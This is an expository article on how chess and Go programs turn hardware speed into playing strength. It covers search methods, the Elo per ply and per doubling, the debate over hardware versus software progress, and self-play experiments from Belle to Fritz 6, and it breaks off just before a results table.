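# Computer chess and Go: how playing strength depends on hardware speed

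## How chess and Go programs turn computing power into playing strength

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in March 2016. Computers became many orders of magnitude faster between the first chess programs of the 1950s and these matches. From the late 1960s on, chess programs played rated games, against people and later against each other, which left a long numerical record of their skill that few other early AI systems have. With this record, researchers can ask how much a given increase in speed improves play, and how much of the progress came from better programs.

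### Looking ahead and scoring

Nearly all chess programs descend from one design by the mathematician Claude Shannon. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) observed that a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every possible move to the end of the game, then working backward from the results. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of 40 moves, there are some 10^120 lines of play. A machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

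So the program has to stop early and estimate. It looks ahead a fixed number of plies, where a ply is one move by one player, so a 6-ply search covers three moves by each side. It then scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a rule that judges a position without looking further ahead. Shannon's illustrative rule gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It deducts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. The king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else.

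To choose a move, the program uses a procedure called minimax, which works back from these scores to the current position, assuming that each side plays its best move. A position takes the highest score among its successors if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is to move. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. The lowest score Black can reach is +1 after White's first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first.

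Evaluating a position in the middle of an exchange gives a misleading score. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, a count of the pieces shows White a queen ahead. Programs therefore add a quiescence search, which continues past the nominal depth, following only captures and sometimes checks, until the position is quiet enough to evaluate. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched a program without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while searching four plies deeper can multiply it by a thousand.

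### Why depth is expensive

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, according to Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991). If every position has W moves, a search of D plies ends in W^D positions. With 35 moves per position, a 6-ply search ends in 35^6, or about 1.84 billion, positions, and each further ply multiplies that number by 35.

Most of this work is unnecessary. Suppose that in Shannon's example the program has found that White's first move is worth +1. It then tries one Black reply to White's second move, and that reply scores −7. It can skip the other two replies, because the second move is now worth at most −7 to White, who will therefore prefer the first. Alpha-beta search applies this shortcut at every level of the tree and arrives at the same value as plain minimax.

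How much it saves depends on the order of the moves. If the program tries White's best move first, and Black's best reply first each time, it scores five positions in the example instead of nine. If it takes White's moves in the order −7, −6, +1, it never gets to skip anything and scores all nine. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the best case in 1975. When the best move always comes first, the number of final positions is

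W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean half of D, rounded up in the first term and down in the second. For 35 moves and 6 plies this gives 35^3 + 35^3 − 1 = 85,749.

| Depth in plies | Final positions, plain minimax | Final positions, alpha-beta with the best move always first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1.84 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 3.0 million |
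| 10 | 2.76 quadrillion | 105 million |

Tournament chess allows about three minutes a move. A computer that scores a million positions a second can score 180 million in that time, enough for plain minimax to search 5 plies deep and for perfectly ordered alpha-beta to search 10.

A program can make a good guess at the best move before it searches to full depth. The usual method is to search to 1 ply, then 2, then 3 and so on, store the best moves in a table, and try those first in the next search. Marsland recalls that early experimenters were surprised that this series of searches was often faster than searching straight to full depth. In Marsland's tests, programs with good tables came close to the theoretical minimum amount of searching at odd depths.

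The effective branching factor, b, is the factor by which search time grows with each extra ply. For perfectly ordered alpha-beta, two more plies multiply the work by 35, so b averages the square root of 35, about 5.9. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* likewise gives about 6 as the lowest b that skipping refuted moves can achieve. Later programs went well below that by searching unpromising moves less deeply. Laskos, in a series of forum posts titled *Branching Factor of top engines*, counted the positions that several programs examined at successive depths and got values of about 4.1 for Crafty, a leading program of the mid-1990s, 3.0 for AnMon from around 2000, 2.5 for Shredder 6 from 2002, and 1.56 for a version of Stockfish from November 2014.

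These tests are small (12 positions for Crafty, 30 for the others), but the trend is clear. The trend also means that a ply is no longer a fixed unit. A modern program that reports a depth of 20 has cut short many lines that an exhaustive 20-ply search would have followed to full depth.

### From rating points per ply to rating points per doubling

Chess measures strength on the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

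expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, 200 points just under 76%, and 400 points about 91%. The formula can be rearranged to convert a match result into a rating difference: D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. A 75% score corresponds to a lead of about 191 points. The international chess federation, FIDE, works from printed tables, which the formula closely approximates according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*. Neither the formula nor the tables can give a finite lead for a player who wins every game, so FIDE (2023) enters a notional 800 points.

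*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chess program with a fixed neural network played the same opponent on different search budgets, measured in visits (passes of the search down the tree). It scored 53.7% with 400 visits and 74.8% with 1,600. The Elo formula converts these scores to rating differences of +26 and +189, a gain of 163 points over two doublings, or about 82 per doubling. (A trend line fitted through more of the data gives 81.) The Elo per doubling is the rating a program gains when it gets twice the speed or time and nothing else changes. It need not be constant. In the same experiment, going from 200 to 400 visits added about 158 points, although single steps were noisy.

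Many of the older experiments varied depth instead of speed and so measured Elo per ply. The effective branching factor connects the two. If each extra ply multiplies search time by b, then x extra plies multiply it by b^x. A processor twice as fast does twice the work in the same time, so it gains the x for which b^x = 2, and that x is 1/log2(b). Hence

Elo per doubling = Elo per ply / log2(b)

With b = 6, log2(b) is 2.58, so doubling the speed adds about 0.39 of a ply. If each ply adds 200 points (a round number for illustration), the doubling adds about 77 points. With b = 2, doubling the speed adds a whole ply.

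The conversion matters most when comparing programs from different periods. In the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength*, a contributor posting as "bob" wrote that an extra ply adds only about 50 points in newer programs, and often takes less than a doubling of time. With the b of 1.56 that Laskos measured for Stockfish, 50 points per ply comes to 78 per doubling, almost the same as in the made-up case of 200 points and b = 6. A fall in Elo per ply from one generation of programs to the next is therefore not by itself evidence that speed has become less valuable.

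The formula assumes that b and the value of a ply are constant over the range in question. Both values should come from the same program, but calculations that combine figures from different sources, such as the Stockfish one, do not guarantee this. "Doubling" must also mean twice the useful work. Regan notes that chess programs get less than the full benefit from extra processing cores, so using two processors instead of one does not double the useful work.

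### Why ratings from different pools do not compare

Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every player's rating in a pool would leave all the predictions unchanged, so games within the pool cannot determine where its zero lies. FIDE calls its scale "an arbitrary one". Regan mentions a proven drift even between the ratings of two human federations, FIDE and the United States federation. The rating rules also change. FIDE used to treat any gap above 400 points as 400, but it stopped doing so for its highest-rated players, as ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* describes.

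Another problem with lists of chess programs is that all the players are machines and may share weaknesses. Before the 1997 match, small systems built from Deep Blue's chips scored 95% in 40 games against commercial PC programs, which put them 300 to 500 points ahead, depending on the rating formula. Hsu dismissed the figure as having "no bearing on the real playing strength", because the chips had repeatedly exploited the same positional weaknesses. Hsu put more trust in games against the grandmasters who worked on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. A small version of Deep Blue scored more than three points against them for each one it lost, which placed it above 2700 on the human scale.

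Some well-known dates rest on comparisons of ratings from separate pools of players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts the year machines overtook the best human rating at 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers and Kasparov's record on the human list was 2851. That year is approximate, because the offset between two such lists could easily exceed 51 points. Go servers also keep separate pools, and Go players traditionally hold kyu and dan ranks, whose steps correspond to handicap stones rather than a fixed winning percentage. No games link Go ratings to chess ratings. A difference measured within one pool is reliable, and the cleanest way to measure one is a self-play match, in which two copies of a program differ only in depth, speed or time.

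### What a faster processor changes

A faster program examines more positions in a given time, so it can search deeper. This improves its play because it applies its evaluation function further down each line, after more of the captures and threats have been resolved. Shannon deliberately left forks and discovered checks out of the evaluation function because look-ahead handles them better, and reserved it for advantages that last beyond the search, such as a sound pawn structure. Deeper search therefore replaces chess knowledge about whatever happens within the depth it reaches.

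Programs can misjudge a position when an unavoidable loss falls just beyond their search depth, a mistake called the horizon effect. Marsland gives a position in which Black will inevitably lose the queen but can first block the attack with four pawns, one after another. Each pawn delays the loss by two plies. An 8-ply search can therefore end with the queen still on the board, so the program counts only the four pawns as lost. Searching a few plies deeper would reveal that the queen is lost too.

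But speed does not change the score that the evaluation function gives to a position. If the function overrates some pawn formation, a faster machine will still aim for it. A few more plies also don't help when the consequences lie dozens of moves away. In a 1979 game between the programs Duchess and Chaos, Duchess moved its bishop aimlessly for 21 moves in a row, and the game went to adjudication after move 111 and more than ten hours of play. Duchess had no plan for winning the endgame beyond avoiding a draw under the 50-move rule. Marsland commented that "there is simply nothing much to be learned through search". But in another endgame, where locked pawns left few legal moves, the program Cray Blitz found the right king move in its 18th round of deepening.

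Each term added to improve the evaluation also slows the program down, so the programmer has to weigh chess knowledge against search depth. Faster hardware shifts that balance. Cray Blitz originally discarded some moves from every position to save time. Marsland reports that a faster computer allowed it to search them all and still keep much of its time-consuming chess knowledge.

Shannon's design suits Go poorly. A player on the full board has about 250 possible moves, compared with 35 in chess. Go also has no quick evaluation comparable to counting the pieces, because all stones are alike and their value depends on which groups will survive. Programs made progress with Monte Carlo tree search, a method introduced in 2006 that judges moves by the average result of many simulated games and worked far better in Go than minimax, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020).

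## Three views of what held the programs back

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Researchers who have looked back on the delay disagree about whether the programs needed faster machines, better ideas, or ideas that only help on faster machines.

### What a binding constraint is

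The binding constraint on chess programs at a given date is the input that, if increased alone, would have raised their strength most. The dispute is over whether that input was hardware or software. Hardware speed has a natural unit, the doubling, but software ideas have none. Comparing the two therefore requires a common measure, such as how much strength the programs would have gained from another ten years of progress in each, or from another million dollars spent on each.

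Arguments about chess and Go tend to run three questions together:

- The marginal question: would more speed have made the programs of the time stronger, and by more than better software would have?
- The counterfactual question: would a milestone, such as beating the world champion, have come sooner with much faster machines and the same ideas?
- The attribution question: what share of the total gain over some period is due to hardware?

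Strictly, the definition covers only the marginal question. An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that both the best program and the typical machine improve over some period, and that the four possible combinations have these ratings:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2000 | 2400 |
| New program | 2300 | 3000 |

At the start of the period, the new machine would have added 400 points and the new program 300, so hardware was the greater limit. Faster machines alone would have brought some milestones forward but not others, because the old program reaches 2400 on the new machine but not 2700. Hardware accounts for 400 of the 1,000 points gained if the machine changes first, and 700 if the program changes first. The 300-point difference appears only when the new program runs on the new machine, and any rule for dividing it between hardware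 and software is a convention.

A small marginal effect can also go with a large share. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, treat playing strength as the output of a production function, the formula economists use to relate output to inputs such as labour and capital. Growth then splits into two parts:

growth in performance ≈ (effect of a unit of computing × growth in computing) + (effect of a unit of better algorithms × growth in algorithms)

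On today's powerful machines, one more unit of computing adds very little strength. But the number of units grew exponentially for decades, so the first product, the gain per unit times the number of units added, can still be the larger one.

### The hardware view

*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) divided the early chess programmers into two camps. The emulation camp wanted computers to play as humans do, perhaps by reasoning explicitly about each move. The engineering camp thought that what works for people may not work for machines. The emulation camp dominated while computer chess was mainly theory. The engineers took over in the 1970s, when programmers found that ratings rose almost linearly with search depth and began to scramble for faster computers.

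Hsu made the case again in *Cracking Go* (2007), an article for IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that selective search, in which a program examines only the moves that make sense by some human reasoning, "never really made progress". He argued that faith in it kept every program at or below the level of an average tournament player until the late 1970s. His main example is Chess 4.x, a series of programs by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University. Slate and Atkin believed that their program played at a level of 1400 to 1600, but when they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000. This is close to a direct test of the marginal question, although it rests on one tournament and on Slate and Atkin's impression of the program's earlier strength.

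Hsu argues that search can substitute for judgment, as it does for forks and discovered checks in Shannon's design. Deep Blue's evaluation function probably assessed a single position no better than an average amateur would, but it assessed 200 million positions a second.

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalls seeing Belle, the chess machine that Ken Thompson and others built at Bell Labs, when he was a graduate student, and wondering what would happen if it ran 1,000 times faster. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, examined 750,000 positions a second, and its designers planned a successor that would examine about a billion. By 1990 Hsu and colleagues were forecasting that "this change alone" might well make the successor stronger than Kasparov or any other human in history. This is the clearest form of the counterfactual claim because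 it changes only the speed. In 2007 Hsu judged the underlying conjecture "partly true". Programs did keep improving with search depth up to the world champion's level, but better evaluation and more selective search brought further gains.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws a general argument about AI research from the history of games. Computing gets exponentially cheaper, but not by much during a single research project, so researchers who want results by the end of the project build in human knowledge. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder for the program to use more computing. Eventually a simpler method that can use the extra computing overtakes it. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely as computing grows.

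Chess and Go are Sutton's first two examples. A program using "massive, deep search" beat Kasparov, which dismayed researchers who had relied on the special structure of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. Programmers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, but their work proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search effectively at scale, together with learning from self-play.

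Sutton's account of computer chess is too simple. He describes most researchers as still favoring human knowledge in 1997, but by Hsu's account the engineers had dominated the field for about two decades by then. Sutton also only partly answers the question of what would have happened if faster hardware had arrived earlier. He predicts which kind of method will win in the long run, but somebody still has to invent the method. Researchers given a 1997 computer in 1967 would still have had to get alpha-beta search, a table of stored positions and a quiescence search working well together.

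Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. To argue that computing power causes the improvement, they rely on experiments by practitioners, who can run the same program for longer and see whether the result improves. They also note that teams kept spending more on hardware even as it became much cheaper, which would make little sense if it did not help. In chess, hardware spending peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, and they acknowledge that their argument may be weaker for the years since.

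The paper's conclusion attributes half or more of all improvement to "computing power (and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". The words in brackets matter a great deal because they mean that, in the invented example, the 300 points that neither the machine nor the program could have produced alone count as gains from hardware.

### The software view

An early version of the software view held that a program with enough chess knowledge would not need to search widely. Its best-known advocate was Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and electrical engineer. He set out the approach in a 1970 book and worked on it for more than 20 years. His program, Pioneer, represented a position as a set of goals. It traced the paths, called trajectories, along which pieces could attack a target, and grouped them with the paths of pieces that could support or obstruct the attack.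 According to the Chessprogramming wiki, this was meant to produce extremely narrow but deep game trees. One tree that Botvinnik published had only 28 positions.

Pioneer never competed. Reznitsky and Chudakoff (1990), who worked on it, reported that it chose moves and followed lines as a highly rated player would, but was too slow for tournament play. Hans Berliner, a chess programmer at Carnegie Mellon University, was much harsher in *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style*, complaining that nobody had ever published a game by Pioneer and that its published solutions included only one of the 60 test problems Botvinnik set in 1970. In one later example, the program's analysis stopped just before a queen check that loses the game.

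Friedel (2020), a science journalist who went to Moscow with Ken Thompson in 1982, describes an informal test. Thompson showed Botvinnik's team a position from 1913 in which Alexander Alekhine had won by sacrificing his queen. Friedel had removed one white pawn, which turned the sacrifice into a losing blunder. Botvinnik noticed the change, but his team worked through their algorithms with pencil and paper and announced that the program would find the sacrifice in under two minutes. The anecdote suggests that the team was fitting its methods to known answers, though the team made this mistake by hand and the visitors never saw the program run.

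Berliner believed in human-style programs and built several, which gives his argument against Botvinnik some weight. He argued that a plan has to work against whatever the opponent does, and that no store of knowledge anticipates everything that can go wrong. He estimated that a program would need to be 20 pages long to judge one of Botvinnik's endgames correctly without search, while searching about 20 more positions could probably give the answer. Chess has many thousands of such situations. His argument is against replacing search with knowledge, and it doesn't address how much knowledge adds to a program that does search.

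Botvinnik blamed the computer. In an interview quoted in a Usenet discussion between Vardi, d'Arcy and Collier, he called the program "completely ready on the conceptual level", but said that its 60,000 lines of code were full of errors. His team had 16 hours of computer time a week, and analysing one position could take six or seven of them. Collier argued that it was too early to dismiss the approach, because nobody had tried it on the supercomputers and special-purpose machines that brute-force programs used. Berliner reports that the organisers of the 1989 world computer championship offered Botvinnik a machine 100 times faster than his own, with travel paid, and that he refused. We can learn little from Pioneer about the value of chess knowledge, because it never produced results that anyone could rate.

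Later supporters of the software view accept wide search and ask how much of the progress came from doing it better. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimates software progress by subtracting the likely contribution of hardware from the total improvement. Grace found the data very noisy, but consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of the progress in both chess and Go.

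Grace's main target in chess is a calculation by David Levy and Monty Newborn, meant to show that each extra ply was worth 200 points. They compared the rise in the best programs' ratings between 1978 and 1989 with the extra plies that faster hardware had allowed, and found a gain of about 200 points per ply. Hardware could explain the whole rise only if software had made almost no progress in 11 years, which Grace finds implausible. Programs from the 2000s differ by hundreds of points on the same hardware. If software did improve in the 1980s, the calculation credited some of its gains to depth. The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish the size of the error, since software may have progressed at a different rate in the 1980s than in the 2000s.

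Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimates that a later version of the program Stockfish would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue did so on a supercomputer. If so, chess had a "hardware overhang", meaning that computers were already fast enough for the task but the algorithms were not good enough to use them. Hippke presents the result as a challenge to Sutton, whom he reads as holding that clever algorithms are worth a factor of two or less. Sutton's essay gives no such figure. Sutton also regards search as one of the two methods that make good use of computing, so a program that searches more efficiently is hard to count as evidence against him.

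Hippke's comparison shows that hardware speed was not an absolute barrier in 1994. It is weaker evidence that programmers in 1994 could have written Stockfish, even with more time or talent, because modern programmers have been able to test their ideas on fast machines over huge numbers of games.

### The joint view

Christiano (2021), an AI alignment researcher, lists three sources of improvement in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third depends on both software and hardware, because programmers design for the machines they have. A modern program makes choices that suit deep searches and plentiful memory, and some of these would have been useless or harmful on an early machine. In a small example of this adaptation, Cray Blitz stopped discarding moves once it had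 a faster computer.

This view can be tested by comparing a new program's lead over an old one on different machines. If adaptation matters, the lead should be larger on faster machines, as in the invented example, where it grows from 300 points on the old machine to 600 on the new one. If software improvements were independent of hardware, the lead would be about the same on any machine. Christiano proposed measuring it on both old and new hardware. Hippke found that Stockfish's advantage shrinks on the slowest machines, those of the 386 era. That fits the prediction, but no program can do very much with so little computing, and that limit would produce the same pattern without deliberate adaptation.

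A program can also benefit from faster hardware used before the game starts. Christiano wanted to exclude, or at least measure separately, opening books, endgame tables and learned rules that took more computing to produce than the older program's developers had available. An old machine can use these results, so a comparison on equal hardware counts them as better software, even though they were computed on a machine that did not exist when the old program was current.

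Christiano asked because he wanted to predict how quickly AI software would improve if research effort grew enormously. If only the number of researchers grew, gains that depend on adapting software to larger machines would not continue at the same rate. A single figure for "software progress" that includes those gains would therefore make his prediction too optimistic.

The joint view may also explain why estimates of hardware's share differ so much. In Thompson and colleagues' regression, hardware explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings. Grace suggests it accounts for about half of the progress, and Hippke, commenting on Christiano's post, put its share at about 30% over the previous 25 years. These estimates cover different periods and use different methods, so some disagreement is expected. But if a large part of the gain needs both inputs, even perfect data would allow a wide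 range of estimates.

Hsu started from the hardware side and came close to the joint view. In the oral history, he says the team at first cared only about speed, but learned while trying to beat Kasparov that the machine also needed chess knowledge. Speed and knowledge compounded, because a deeper search got more out of the same knowledge.

### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on six points:

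| Point | Hardware view | Software view | Joint view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an extra ply | Large, and mostly an effect of speed | Overstated wherever programs improved along with machines | Depends on what the program can do with the depth |
| Returns at high strength | Stay high up to champion level | Fall, leaving further progress to ideas | Fall for an old program, less so for one designed for faster machines |
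| Deep Blue's strength | Speed | Chess knowledge and search methods | Knowledge made more valuable by deep search |
| New programs on old hardware | A modest gain | A large gain | A gain that grows with the machine |
| The advance in Go | More computing | New algorithms | Algorithms that became useful once machines were fast enough |
| Other problems | Computing usually dominates | The balance varies with the room for better algorithms | The balance varies with how closely algorithms depend on scale |

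Self-play matches can address the first two rows, because they hold the program fixed. Deep Blue is harder to interpret. The 1996 version was level with Kasparov after four games, then lost the last two when Kasparov found its weaknesses. Hsu concluded that speed alone had not been enough. In redesigning the chip for 1997, he put adjustable chess knowledge first and speed second, and the team gave up a possible further speed-up of two to four times to work on knowledge. In effect, they judged that more knowledge would then help more than doubling the speed once or twice again. But their machine already searched very fast, so their choice does not show that a slow machine with the same knowledge would have won. Michael Nielsen, replying to Sutton, calls Deep Blue a hybrid of deep chess knowledge and massive search.

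In Go the disagreement is partly about what counts as hardware progress. *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), a New York Times article published two months after Deep Blue's victory, called Deep Blue's approach "powerless against the intricacies of Go". Hsu still expected that approach to produce a champion by about 2017. AlphaGo won in 2016, but it used neural networks and a different kind of search. Sutton counts this as a victory for computing power, because learning and search can both use so much of it. Someone who holds the software view can count the same networks as new ideas. The dispute would narrow if it were known how well the older programs would have played on the newer machines, and how well the newer methods would have played on the older ones.

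The views also differ on how well findings from games apply to other problems. Sutton finds the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision, and Thompson and colleagues extend their analysis to weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Grace found that gains from better algorithms in the six areas studied were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, but warned that people may notice and measure the problems where progress is unusually fast. A commenter on Christiano's post raised the opposite worry about chess. Choosing a game with a long, consistent record of improvement excludes problems that a single breakthrough solved early on, and on other problems one new paper can cut the computing needed by many orders of magnitude.

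## What an extra level of search is worth: matches between copies of one program

The earliest attempts to measure the value of search date from 1978. In a thesis on the chess program Technology, James Gillogly drew a "technology curve" plotting playing strength against computing power on a logarithmic scale. Monty Newborn counted the positions that various programs examined in three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, and compared the counts with the programs' tournament results. He suggested that a program gains about 100 rating points each time its speed doubles.

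Newborn's programs differed in much more than speed, though, so some of the gains attributed to speed may have come from better software. Grace found the same flaw in Levy and Newborn's later estimate of 200 points per ply. Self-play matches avoid this problem.

### From Belle to The Turk

Ken Thompson played the first of these matches with Belle, then the world computer champion. In each 20-game match, one copy searched one ply deeper than the other. Belle at 4 plies beat Belle at 3 plies by 16 to 4, and Belle at 5 plies beat Belle at 4 by 14.5 to 5.5. By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to leads of 241 and 168 points. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports an average lead of 246 points per ply over all five matches, which went up to 8 plies. The later plies seemed to be worth as much as the earlier ones.

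For a second experiment, Thompson and Joe Condon had every version from 4 to 9 plies play 20 games against every other version. This time the average gain was 217 points per ply. Condon and Thompson compared the results with Newborn's figure of 100 points per doubling. With an effective branching factor of 5.5, an extra ply takes 5.5 times as much work, which is log2(5.5), or 2.46, doublings, so it should be worth about 250 points. The results matched this prediction between 4 and 6 plies, but at greater depths the ratings grew more slowly. They left any major conclusions to the reader.

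Other programmers repeated the experiment over the next 15 years:

| Program | Published | What differed between the copies | Games (per match) | Average gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | Depth, 3 to 8 plies | 100 (20) | 246 per ply |
| Belle | 1983 | Depth, 4 to 9 plies | 300 (20) | 217 per ply |
| TechMate | 1988 | Search time | 6,882 (32 to 1,367) | 156 per doubling |
| Hitech | 1990 | Depth, 4 to 9 plies | 1,056 including Lotech (16) | 195 per ply |
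| Lotech | 1990 | Depth, 4 to 9 plies | as above | 232 per ply |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | Number of processors | 450 (50) | 109 per doubling |
| Phoenix | 1996 | Depth, 3 to 9 plies | 120 (20) | 228 per ply |
| The Turk | 1997 | Depth, 3 to 9 plies | 480 (80) | about 200 per ply |

The gains per ply are very similar, even though the programs came from different teams and ran on very different machines. The matches don't clearly show whether the gains shrink with depth. TechMate, which played on two Atari ST home computers, gained slightly less at longer search times, but it played few games at those times. Phoenix did worse than expected only in its last match, 9 plies against 8. The Turk's deeper copy, by contrast, scored steadily higher from 6 plies on.

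Zugzwang, a parallel program, covers the widest range of speeds. Its author, Peter Mysliwietz, varied the number of processors so that each copy searched roughly twice as fast as the one before. Nine doublings multiply the speed by about 500, and at 109 points each they add up to some 980 points. Mysliwietz found no sign of diminishing returns.

### Hitech against Lotech

Hans Berliner's team tested knowledge and depth together. They made Lotech, a version of their chess machine Hitech with a much simpler evaluation function. It considered material, pawn structure and how central the pieces were, but left out king safety and other specialised knowledge. Six versions of each program, searching 4 to 9 plies deep, all played each other in 16-game matches.

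When Arsenault (1999), in *Suggested chess experiment*, proposed matches of this kind to a newsgroup, Robert Hyatt, the author of the program Crafty, replied by typing out the full results. He mistyped a few entries, but the row totals are enough to correct them. These are Hitech's scores out of 16:

| Hitech's depth | Against Lotech at the same depth | Against Lotech one ply deeper | Against Lotech two plies deeper |
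|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 7 | 13 | 11 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 13.5 | 14 | – |
| 9 | 13.5 | – | – |

When Hitech searched to 4 plies, its additional knowledge was worth one ply, since Lotech played equally well when it searched to 5 plies. At 6 and 7 plies, the knowledge was worth about two plies. Hyatt estimated three, because he considered Lotech at 9 plies equal to Hitech at 6, but Lotech won that match 9.5 to 6.5.

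The same knowledge seems to have been worth more when the search was deeper, as the joint view predicts and as Hsu later found with Deep Blue. The evidence is suggestive at best. At equal depth, Hitech scored 36 out of 48 in the three shallower matches and 40 out of 48 in the three deeper ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Against a Lotech searching one ply deeper, Hitech's score rose steadily from 8 to 14 as the searches deepened. That rise is harder to attribute to chance, although each score comes from only 16 games.

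These matches also can't show whether adding knowledge improves play more than adding speed. The programs searched to a fixed depth rather than for a fixed time, so Hitech was at no disadvantage if its evaluation took longer.

The Hitech results also show that the average gain per ply depends on how it is calculated. In matches between versions one ply apart, the deeper version scored 79% for Hitech and 85% for Lotech, which the Elo formula converts to 234 and 301 points per ply. The published averages of 195 and 232 come from the whole tournament, including games against the other program and between versions several plies apart. Berliner's team themselves questioned whether self-play gives rating differences of the right size. Two copies of a program evaluate positions the same way, so the deeper one finds nearly everything its opponent finds and a little more. It has no such advantage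 over a program with a different evaluation function.

### How little a 20-game match can measure

Suppose that the deeper copy wins a 20-game match with 15 points, a score of 75%. The Elo formula makes it 191 points stronger. If each game is simply a win or a loss, the standard error of the score is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) = 0.097

A 95% confidence range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true expected score could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. That corresponds to an Elo lead of about 40 to 480 points for the extra ply, and the upper figure is more than twice the estimate.

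Draws narrow the range somewhat because they reduce the spread of game results. If the 15 points came from 12 wins and 6 draws, the standard error falls to 0.075 and the range becomes roughly 70 to 380 rating points. This is still far too wide to distinguish a ply worth 150 points from one worth 250.

Twenty games are often enough to show which copy is stronger. Ciarrochi (2006), in *table for detecting significant difference between two engines*, simulated matches between equal programs and found that a score of 67.5% over 20 games is good evidence, at the usual 5% level, that the winner is better. But nobody doubted that the deeper copy was better, and detecting diminishing returns takes more games because it means comparing the winning margins of two matches, each with its own error. If one ply is worth 200 rating points and the next only 150, the expected scores are 76% and 70%. Assuming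 every game is a win or a loss, each match needs about 470 games before a gap of that size is statistically significant at the 95% level.

Ernst Heinz, a computer scientist and the author of the chess program DarkThought, made this objection to the whole series of experiments, building on an earlier criticism by Mysliwietz. In *Self-Play Experiments Revisited*, Heinz (2000) re-analysed the published matches in chess, as well as similar ones in checkers and Othello. He concluded that none of them demonstrated diminishing returns with confidence. He estimated that it would take about 400 games per version to show that the effect exists and at least 1,000 to measure it. (Arsenault had guessed that 16 would be enough.)

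Heinz's objection applies equally to claims that the gains are constant. Zugzwang's gains could have declined considerably over the nine doublings, even though they look steady, because a 50-game match that shows a gain of 109 points has a 95% range of roughly 15 to 225. The averages are more reliable because they pool all the games. Heinz put Zugzwang's overall gain between 76 and 143 points per doubling. The Turk's deeper copy scored about 76% over 480 games, which puts its average gain somewhere between 165 and 240 points per ply. By the late 1990s, the matches had firmly established that an extra ply added a lot of strength at depths of 3 to 9 plies, but not whether the ninth ply added less than the fourth.

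In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997), Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues argued instead that the decline is hidden because chess programs searching up to 9 plies still make so many mistakes. Self-play games are also unusually long, which gives the deeper copy many chances to exploit an error. In a companion paper, *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (1997), Junghanns and Schaeffer called the apparently linear gain in chess misleading and attributed it to properties of the game and its programs. Heinz doubted that the evidence for these claims would survive a proper statistical test. The obvious next step was to play many more games at greater depths.

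### The Fritz 6 experiment

Heinz ran self-play matches from December 1999 with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. Earlier experimenters had used their own programs, several of them on special hardware, so nobody else could repeat their work. Anyone could buy Fritz 6, and its publisher, ChessBase, added the necessary self-play options at Heinz's request.

In each of seven matches, at depths from 5 to 12 plies, one copy searched one ply deeper than the other. Heinz drew the openings from a large, varied book and used each one twice, with the colours reversed. He turned off learning so the copies could not change during a match, and gave both the same amount of memory for stored positions. To check that the book was fair, he had two identical 8-ply copies play 2,500 games, in which White scored 51.4%.

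The depths are nominal because the setting controlled only how many rounds of deepening Fritz completed. Fritz still used all its usual methods for extending some lines and cutting others short.

Heinz's first report covers 14,650 handicap games, with 3,000 in each of the three shallowest matches but only 1,050 in each of the three deepest. *Self-Play* (Haworth, 2003) gives later results with 3,000 games in every match. The percentages below come from the later results, and the last column gives the ratings from the first report for comparison.

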